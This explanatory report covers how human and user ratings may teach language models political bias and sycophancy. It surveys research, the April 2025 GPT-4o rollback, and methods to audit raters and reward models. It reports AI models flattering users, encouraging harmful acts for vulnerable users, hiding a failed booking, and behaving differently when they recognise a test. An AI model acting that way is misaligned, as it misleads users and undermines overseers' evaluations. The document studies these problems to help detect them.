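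In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement for each pair, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, which is compatible with biased raters.

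The researchers then trained new reward models on true and false statements or answers, without any preference ratings. The data came from four collections, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The researchers searched for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. They trained models of three sizes on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually favored them more strongly.

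Partisan raters are very unlikely to have caused this lean, because nobody had rated the answers by preference. Fulay and colleagues also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones might share superficial features, such as fewer negative words. A simple model based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections, and the researchers leave the cause unexplained.

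The reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on climate change, renewable energy and labor unions, but right-leaning ones higher on taxation. Left-leaning statements on climate change may also be closer to the scientific evidence, so part of their advantage may reflect accuracy. The models may also have picked up associations between political language and reliable sources during their initial training on internet text. Fulay and colleagues did not train comparable reward models for a goal unrelated to truth, so it is unclear whether truthfulness itself had much to do with the result.

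*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* measured the positions of 43 language models and found that they appeared moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another. To attribute any one of these positions to raters, a researcher would have to show that it became more common after training on their choices, and that raters with the opposite politics would have moved it the other way.

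## When the user is also the rater

The crowd workers who chose between corrections and persuasive falsehoods were judging responses to an imaginary user's misconceptions. A chatbot's real users may be rating corrections of their own beliefs, as when someone asks why Clinton went to jail, reads that she did not, and clicks the thumbs-down button.

Companies have good reasons to want thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that the data cost nothing, allow continuous training without paid labelling, and reflect the satisfaction that companies already want to increase. But users who rate an answer usually see only that one, without a second answer that might alert them to a dispute. They also choose whether to rate, so the ratings may come mainly from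 people who were unusually pleased or annoyed.

### The author-coupling conjecture

When users rate answers to their own questions, an answer that agrees with the rater also agrees with the user. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic models than rating by independent people.

The simple model of choice used earlier shows roughly how large the difference could be. Suppose Clinton's critics ask why she went to jail. With the values from Schwalbe and colleagues' larger sample, the critics would choose the false answer 60% of the time, and an evenly split pool of independent raters would choose it 42% of the time. The false answer would score 0.41 points above the true one under the critics' ratings and 0.34 points below it under the pool's. If a model gave the false answer 20% of the time before training, then by the covariance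 theorem, training at strength 2 would raise this to 36% with the critics' ratings and lower it to 11% with the pool's.

With the starting values from Pfänder and Altay's review, the correct answer leads in both cases, so author-coupled rating would only slow the model's improvement.

A mixed pool of raters protects the truth because a falsehood can win only if a large majority of them favor it. That protection disappears when the people who rate a falsehood are the ones who find it agreeable, even if a company has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users.

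The conjecture could still be wrong. People often ask questions because they need the right answer. Someone who wants to know whether they can still register to vote has more to lose from a pleasing falsehood than a hired rater does. Hired raters who have to guess what the user wants may also overestimate how much the user wants agreement. Contractors who write prompts for pay, as Meta's did for Llama 2, may ask about things they don't care about or invent opinions they don't hold.

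A good test would keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the rater. Researchers could ask people who hold a known false belief to write questions that reveal it, then produce one answer that agrees and one that corrects them. Three groups would choose between the same two answers:

| Who chooses | Possible reasons to prefer the agreeing answer |
|---|---|
| The person who wrote the question | It matches their belief, and the other answer corrects them personally |
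| Someone else who shares the belief | It matches their belief, and they expect it to please the user |
| Someone else who does not share the belief | They expect it to please the user |

If outsiders who share the user's belief chose the agreeing answer more often than outsiders who do not, the difference would measure how much raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. If the users themselves chose it more often still, being corrected personally would seem to matter too. The researchers could then train one reward model on the users' choices and another on the outsiders' choices, and see which produced the more sycophantic language model.

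Comparing existing datasets would be much less informative. Anthropic's crowd workers, for example, rated their own conversations, but a dataset from independent raters would probably also differ in its prompts, its instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

### How people rate a chatbot that agrees with them

People give higher ratings to chatbots that take their side in personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

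The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (the instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person facing it to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, while the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

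The table shows how much higher raters scored the agreeable replies. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
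| Belief that they were in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |

Judging by the margin of error, individual quality ratings in the live conversations had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference of 0.46 is about a third of a standard deviation. If we drew one participant at random from each group, the one with the agreeable chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward about 0.37 points higher for agreement.

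This preference is moderate, and part of it may be a dislike of harsh criticism. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Users might have liked a chatbot that gently mentioned the other person's side of the story more than one instructed to judge their conduct morally unacceptable.

The results for imagined conflicts also bear on the author-coupling conjecture. Participants who imagined a conflict had done nothing wrong, yet they preferred the agreeable reply at least as strongly as people discussing their own behaviour. It seems that people can reward agreement simply because they have taken the user's point of view, as hired raters may do when they try to infer what a user wants. The comparison doesn't properly test this, because the conflicts and conversation lengths also differed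 and nobody rated the replies as an outsider.

Personal conflicts rarely have a correct answer that a researcher can look up, so these experiments do not show that people reward false statements. The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues, comes closer to politics. It reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

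In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question those views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable versions offered facts, while others only validated or disagreed.

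Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them over ones that challenged their beliefs. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A company that asked its users to report political bias might therefore receive complaints mainly about answers that disagreed with them.

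The third experiment suggests that agreement can be separated into one-sided facts, which made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, and validation, which made the conversation more enjoyable. If users give a thumbs-up mostly because they enjoyed the conversation, a model could get one without misleading anyone. For example, it could tell one of Clinton's critics that it understands their anger about her emails, and then say that she never went to jail. But if users also give a thumbs-up because an answer seems unbiased, and answers that take their side seem unbiased to them, their ratings may reward one-sided facts too.

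Even then, facts chosen to favor one side can all be true. The experiments measured attitudes to policies and did not ask people to choose between a pleasing falsehood and an unwelcome truth.

### What a model learns from users' ratings

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model on this kind of feedback. They used language models to simulate the users, because testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They then repeatedly collected its conversations with the simulated users and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

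In one setting, simulated users asked about political topics in ways that revealed their opinions, and gave better ratings to answers that agreed with them. The model was already fairly sycophantic before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views. Because the researchers built this preference into the users, the result shows how a model responds to ratings that reward political agreement, but not how common such ratings are.

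Another setting shows that a small minority of users can affect training. Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated the chatbot well for sensible advice, but a few, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, preferred encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the profiles did not say outright that the user was gullible.

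Suppose encouragement earns one point from 2% of users and loses one point with everyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, but a model that could recognise the 2% would gain points by encouraging only them. Similarly, a few believers in a conspiracy theory would have little influence in a shared pool of raters, but if they rated their own conversations, their ratings could teach a model to confirm the theory whenever a user sounds like them. Williams and colleagues tested small minorities only in the therapy setting, so the political example is an extrapolation.

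Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model normally doesn't know who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did. Having people rate replies to their own messages could therefore increase sycophancy even if they are no more biased than other raters, because their messages contain clues about what each of them will reward.

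Existing tests often missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran a toxic-language test and two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

The remedies were only partly successful. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful advice but improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training often helped. But in a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that it had booked a ticket and instead learned to discourage the user from travelling. In the political and therapy settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model could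 still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

When the researchers let a model trained on the therapy setting write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency that Kunda described. They caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

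These experiments show what could happen under fairly extreme assumptions. Small models played both the chatbot and most of the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so they are not limited to one model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which feedback from users probably made a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It then published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed by a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second, the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

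OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

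Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.8 points above an agreeing answer, while the signal from users' clicks scores the agreeing answer 1.2 points above the correction. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.40 points. If they make up half, the agreeing answer leads by 0.20 points, even though neither signal has changed.

The two accounts leave some doubt about how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was. The first describes it as a normal part of training and says that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second says the update added a signal based on it. Neither account separates the effect of this data from that of the other changes.

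Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of approval it had trained the model to earn.

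The clearest warning came from experts at OpenAI, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

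By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer interested users an early trial.

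OpenAI also said it would change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might help if people eventually regret bad advice or tire of flattery. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot, so a company that measured satisfaction by return visits could reward the same behaviour again. However, what people say they intend to do after one conversation is weak evidence of how satisfied they will be over months.

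The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can make an overly agreeable model look like an improvement, and that a leading company's tests could miss the problem. It is weak evidence about partisan falsehood, because neither account reports an increase in false political claims or analyses users' politics, and people can enjoy praise without having a political identity to defend. Still, a model that had learned to tell each side what it wanted to hear might have passed the same trial, since users on both sides would have been pleased.

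### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Chatbots still adapted political information to their users in early 2026. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Language models played users with different political outlooks and held multi-turn conversations with the chatbots without stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, and adapted most to users with extreme views.

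The chatbots also expressed more or less confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking. This is closer to learned untruthfulness than flattery is, because the evidence for a claim about vaccines does not depend on the user's politics. The audit could not show whether the chatbots learned to do this from ratings. They might equally have learned it by imitating human conversation.

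Companies seem able to reduce sycophancy. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A model that learns to disagree more can evidently overdo it, and users would have good reason to give such answers a thumbs-down.

These results do not include sycophancy scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. We also cannot safely assume that they behave like their predecessors, since the GPT-4o update quickly changed an existing model's behaviour.

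Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how such awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model corrects users more readily during tests, its sycophancy scores will understate how sycophantic it is with real users.

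Test results also depend on how researchers access a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each that tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 responded to delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Researchers held some through the chat interface and others through the API, which programmers use. The results differed considerably between the two, but researchers almost never test the chat interface that ordinary people use.

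A more useful test for political questions would therefore use the ordinary app and long, natural conversations. Researchers could have Clinton's critics and supporters ask each model the same factual questions, and count how often its answers became less accurate when the truth was unwelcome to the user.

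## How to detect motivated rating in preference data

Testing a finished chatbot can show that it tells people what they want to hear, but not whether raters taught it to do so. To find that out, developers must examine the ratings or collect new ones. An ordinary log of choices is little help because it doesn't record which answer was true or what the rater hoped was true. Several methods supply part of that information, but each leaves some doubt about whether a wrong choice came from motive, prior belief, ignorance or carelessness.

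### Test questions with known answers

A developer can slip test pairs, each with one true and one false answer, into a rater's normal work. The truth favours Democrats in half the pairs, as with the Clinton question, and Republicans in the other half. To mirror the Clinton question, the developer could use one about how long Donald Trump spent in prison after his 2024 conviction in New York. (The judge imposed no prison sentence.) A rater who is right about Trump and wrong about Clinton may lean Republican, although one result like this could easily be chance.

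The developer needs an answer key, a few dozen test pairs per rater and some idea of each rater's politics. The developer measures how often a rater picks the truth when it suits their politics, then subtracts how often they pick it when the falsehood suits them instead. A rater who is careless or knows little about politics will make both kinds of mistake about equally and score near zero. Careless raters also make mistakes on very easy neutral questions, so the test should include some to tell the two apart. A large difference indicates a political lean, which could come from a motive, an honest prior belief or reading only one side's news.

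The mirrored pairs must also be equally hard. If the myth about Clinton is more plausible than the one about Trump, even neutral raters will appear slightly biased toward Republicans. Comparing both parties' supporters on the same pairs helps, since an unusually plausible myth should mislead both groups.

When it is unclear which side a claim favours, members of the public can rate it. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) gave Americans quizzes with three true and three false news items, and offered $1 to anyone who picked out the true ones within a minute. Respondents then rated how favourably each item reflected on the Republican Party, or would have if it had been true, and the average rating became the item's partisan score.

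### A regression for each rater

A regression gets more out of the same choices. Let *t* be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Let *c* be ½ for an answer that suits the rater's politics, −½ for one that suits the other side, and 0 for a neutral one. The probability that the rater picks answer A over answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta\,(t_A - t_B) + \alpha\,(c_A - c_B) + \kappa\,(t_A c_A - t_B c_B)\big)$$

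Here θ measures how much truth affects the choice, and α measures how much political fit does. The interaction, κ, measures whether truth affects the choice more when it suits the rater. Angelucci and Prat used a similar formula, without the interaction but with a separate difficulty term for each news item. In both formulas, a rater's general trust in news cancels out.

Estimating κ requires some pairs in which both answers favor the same side, such as a true and a false claim that both flatter Republicans. The table shows how often three imaginary raters pick the true answer.

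| Rater | Only the truth suits them | Only the falsehood suits them | Both suit them | Neither suits them | θ | α | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 50% | 77% | 73% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reads one side's news | 88% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Poorly informed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

For the partisan, the four percentages correspond to log-odds of 2.2, 0, 1.2 and 1.0. Their average gives a θ of 1.1, and the gap between the last two gives a κ of 0.2. Half the gap between the first two is 1.1, and subtracting half of κ leaves an α of 1.0.

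On mirrored pairs alone, a partisan rater looks almost the same as one who reads only one side's news, but pairs whose answers both favour the same side can distinguish them. The rater who reads one side's news recognises true claims that favour their own side but finds the other side's true claims no more credible than false ones, perhaps because they have never heard the true ones. This is probably due to a lack of information, but κ does not rule out motivated reasoning, since people may also be motivated to dismiss unwelcome truths.

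The regression cannot distinguish a poorly informed rater from an inattentive one. A rater who would get 90% right with full attention, but clicks at random on three pairs out of four, also averages 60%. The easy neutral questions separate the two. To tell whether raters favor answers that match their own views or the user's, the developer can vary the politics of the imaginary user who asks the question and add a term to the regression for whether an answer matches that user's view.

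The regression needs many choices from each person. With ten mirrored pairs of each kind, the partisan's lean of 1.1 has a margin of error of about 1.2, so the true lean could be zero. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin falls to about 0.4, but few raters will judge 200 test pairs about politics.

Hierarchical models make better use of sparse data by combining each rater's choices with how raters usually behave. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare, fits a Bradley-Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician and limits how extreme these can become. If raters' political leans average 0.3 and typically differ from that by 0.5, a hierarchical model would shrink a lean of 1.1 estimated from 20 pairs to about 0.6.

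A bias across the whole pool of raters is easier to measure, but it can be small. Angelucci and Prat estimate that 82% of people would pick the true story from a typical pair, and that partisans were about 2 percentage points more likely to do so when it reflected well on their party than when it reflected badly. To measure this difference with a margin of error of 2 points, a developer would need around 2,800 choices with a favorable true story and as many with an unfavorable one. The effect is far smaller than those in the headline experiments by Gawronski and Schwalbe, probably because journalists had picked the true stories for their importance and most items were close to politically neutral. A developer who tested raters on such items would learn little about how they handle the Clinton question.

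### Changing the task at random

After a regression finds a lean, a developer can look for its cause by changing one feature of the task for a random half of the pairs and checking whether α shrinks. The table lists the expected changes.

| Cause of the lean | Pay for correct choices | Add evidence the rater trusts | Build the answers around the rater's own guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere support for a party | Shrinks | Changes little | Remains, unless correct choices also pay |
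| Honest prior belief or one-sided news | Changes little, unless the rater looks things up | Shrinks | Disappears |
| Wanting the claim to be true | Shrinks partly | Shrinks partly | Remains |

Carelessness does not produce a lean, but if payment makes raters more careful, θ should rise.

The last column describes a test adapted from Thaler's experiment, which separated motive from prior belief. The rater guesses a number, then chooses between two answers, one in which the true figure is higher than the guess and one in which it is lower. A consistent preference for the answer that suits the rater's politics suggests a motive. The test works only for numerical facts, and raters would probably notice that it was not ordinary work, so it suits a small study of a rater pool better than routine monitoring.

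If payment makes no difference, the incentive may have been too weak. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected labels suggested by an AI, a task with right and wrong answers. Bonuses for the top performers did not meaningfully change how well people did. Annotators who doubted they could reach the top had little reason to try harder, so a developer would do better to pay for each correct choice, as Stein and colleagues did.

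Political cues are also easy to vary. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) attached party names at random to 200 statements from election manifestos and asked ten coders whether each statement was for or against immigration. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as favouring immigration if it carried the Greens' name. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which repeats the analysis, reports that the name of the far-right Freedom Party made coders more likely to classify a statement as opposing immigration. The names of centrist parties had no effect.

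These coders were not necessarily biased towards any party. They relied on the names mainly when a statement was ambiguous, and guessing that an unclear sentence from the Greens favours immigration is reasonable. To look for a motive, researchers must test whether a cue affects people differently depending on their own politics. *Partisan Motivated Reasoning and Misinformation in the Media* describes a suitable design, in which Democrats and Republicans read true or false information attributed to CNN, Fox News or no named source. The results suggest that people did not judge articles by their source alone. A developer could likewise delete "according to Fox News" from half the copies of an answer, but cannot remove a cue that is the subject of the question, as in the Clinton question.

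### Why a committed partisan passes a consistency test

Developers can also check whether each rater's judgments are consistent, which requires neither an answer key nor knowledge of the rater's politics. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four such checks. A rater should judge an item the same way on two occasions, in two equivalent wordings, and with the two answers in either order. The rater's judgments of different items that involve the same value should also correlate. For the first three checks, the score is the share of items on which the two judgments match. On a scale from 0 to 100, judgments up to 15 points apart can count as a match.

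Ghafouri and colleagues applied the check for repetition to PRISM and the check for wording to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When PRISM raters scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges with the same model. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from raters with no real opinion.

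Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract reports this gap as the shift in the mean from filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the mean only about half as far. Some of the gap may also be an artifact of the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

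None of these checks would expose a committed partisan. A rater who is certain that Clinton went to jail will pick the false answer again on a different day, whichever side of the screen it appears on and however the user words the question. The same rater will probably favour the same party on related questions, and so do well on the fourth check too.

Filtering raters for consistency could increase the share of partisans in the pool. A rater who picks the falsehood 95% of the time repeats their own choice about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). An honest but unsure rater who picks the truth 60% of the time repeats their choice only 52% of the time. If 30 of 100 raters are committed partisans and the developer drops the 50 least consistent raters, the partisan share may rise from 30% to 60%.

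Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot. Raters may understand a word such as "helpful" differently, and each may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. For this they recommend differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that asks whether people of equal ability but from different groups do equally well on a given question. A developer would match raters by their score on neutral questions, *S*, and fit

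$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a + b\,S + g\,G + h\,S\,G$$

where *G* is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. If *h* is zero, *g* is the gap between the parties at every level of skill. If *h* is not zero, the gap changes with skill, as Kahan expected it to among numerate partisans. Suppose that among raters who got eight of ten neutral questions right, 85% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans answer the Clinton question correctly. The gap at that level is then 1.3 in log-odds.

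Matching removes most of the effect of general knowledge and carelessness, but not the effect of what each side has heard or wants to believe. It also needs plenty of data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checked test items in several languages using this regression and an older technique that compares groups separately within each band of scores. The older technique gave no result for about 32% of item-language pairs because too few cases fell into some bands. A company with a few hundred raters could easily have the same problem.

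Records of how raters read may help identify carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected reading behaviour along with preferences, including estimates of which words each rater looked at. A rater who never looked at one of the answers was presumably not comparing them. But partisan raters may also stop reading once they find an answer they like, so a quick choice does not prove indifference.

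### Agreement, explanations and accuracy

Agreement between raters is an even worse guide to partisanship than a rater's consistency with their own judgments. Two raters who each pick a falsehood 90% of the time agree with each other 82% of the time, while two who each pick it 50% of the time agree 50% of the time. A company that drops raters who often disagree with the others might drop the few who were right.

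Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material might lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no direct evidence that the effect has occurred in preference data. Their arithmetic, however, applies to any bias that raters share.

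If 20% of ratings come from people in such a state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer, the overall rate at which raters pick that kind of answer rises by 3 points, however many ratings the company collects. If the split would otherwise be even, this gives the favoured answer a reward advantage of 0.12. Shared conditions also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

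Developers usually test a reward model on choices they held back from training. If the same raters made those choices, a model that has learned the raters' bias will still predict the choices well. An auditor therefore needs ratings from outsiders, or signs that ratings change with the conditions in which they are made. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift during a working session and for sudden changes shared by many raters. To detect political bias, one could compare how raters judge answers to the same factual questions before and after an election. Such checks work best with an identifier for each rater, which datasets do not always include.

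Raters' own explanations are not much more reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose between chatbot answers in 20 pairs. On four of the pairs, they then had to justify the answer they had rejected, which the next page presented as their choice. Participants failed to point out the switch 91% of the time, which psychologists call choice blindness. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the Devil, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

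The experiment shows that people can explain a choice they never made, so a rater's stated reasons are weak evidence of the real ones. It does not show that the choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after the choice. Partisans might be harder to fool. In earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the switches when the subject was their own moral and political attitudes.

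A reward model's overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when bad labels change many of its preferences. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but changed which answer it preferred in about 11% of test pairs. Statistical tests could detect the change, but they required several trained models or a clean one for comparison. Partisan errors would be much rarer. In the earlier estimate, only 500 comparisons in a million set a partisan falsehood against the truth, so overall accuracy would barely change even if raters got all of them wrong.

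### Auditing the finished reward model

A developer who knows nothing about the raters can still test what the reward model learned. For each mirrored question, the developer subtracts the false answer's score from the true answer's score. Suppose the true answer scores 0.4 points higher on average when it favours Democrats and 1.6 points higher when it favours Republicans. The midpoint, 1.0, measures how strongly the model rewards truth, and half the difference, 0.6, measures its lean towards Republicans. If the lean were larger than the reward for truth, the model would, on average, score one side's falsehoods above the truth.

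To test for user-agreement, the developer can then add the user's opinion to each prompt and score the same answers again. *One Bias After Another* (2026) ran this test on mathematics and general knowledge questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, public reward models switched to it on 12% to 87% of the questions they had got right without the suggestion, depending on the model and the set of questions.

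Existing political audits mostly don't account for whether statements are true. Fulay and colleagues matched their political statements by topic but not by accuracy. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys, which have no correct answers. Elle converted each reward model's scores for the possible replies into percentages and compared them with the replies of different groups of Americans. When the groups were ranked by how closely they matched each model, the order was broadly similar across all seven models, and people from the American South with less formal education matched most closely.

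That is unexpected given the left lean Fulay and colleagues measured, especially since both audits included UltraRM and a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant. A reward model's apparent political lean evidently depends heavily on the questions and method used to test it.

Overall scores can also hide bias. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones, and the two tendencies cancel in the total. A political audit should therefore report each topic separately. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly even preferred irrelevant replies to coherent stereotypical ones. Adding an irrelevant answer to each political question would show whether a model prefers true answers or just avoids the subject.

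Even a good audit cannot show where a political lean came from, since Fulay and colleagues found one in reward models trained only on facts. To test whether the lean came from raters, a developer could have Democrats and Republicans judge the same pairs, train one reward model on each group's choices from the same starting point, and audit both. A lean that both models shared would probably come from a source other than the raters, or from a bias common to both parties.

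### Missing data, disputed facts and differences of value

Preference datasets often lack the information these methods need. Elle lists nine characteristics of the people in PRISM, including age and religion but not political affiliation. HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, originally gave only the average of five people's scores, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update added the individual scores.

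Asking raters about their politics is also awkward, because they may fear losing work and give a false answer. A developer can avoid the question by coding model answers as favouring Republicans or Democrats. The sign of α then shows which way a rater leans. But this infers people's politics without asking them, as do models that estimate raters' viewpoints from their choices, and the estimates would need the same protection as a direct answer.

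Someone also has to decide what is true. Angelucci and Prat relied on a panel of mainstream journalists and do not claim that the selection was objective. If the people who write an answer key lean left, conservatives who disagree with it will look biased. Questions about court records and election results are safer than questions about the effect of gun laws on crime, but they are also simpler, and Cefala and colleagues found that simple topics provoke less motivated reasoning than complex ones. A test that both parties accept as fair may therefore understate the bias.

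Many questions have no single correct answer to put in an answer key. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters labelled online comments about LGBTQ+ news, deciding among other things whether each counted as "hope speech". Their labels varied more with their politics than with their sexual orientation, and the differences carried over into models trained on each party's labels. Deciding what counts as hopeful involves values, so neither party was necessarily making a mistake. Some developers deliberately ask for such judgments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, told raters to rank answers by their own "personal preferences, values, and interests", so a conservative who ranked the more conservative answer first was following instructions.

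Raters' values can also affect how they judge factual pairs. A rater may reject the correct answer about Clinton because it lectures the user, so the two answers in a test pair should differ in the fact and in as little else as possible.

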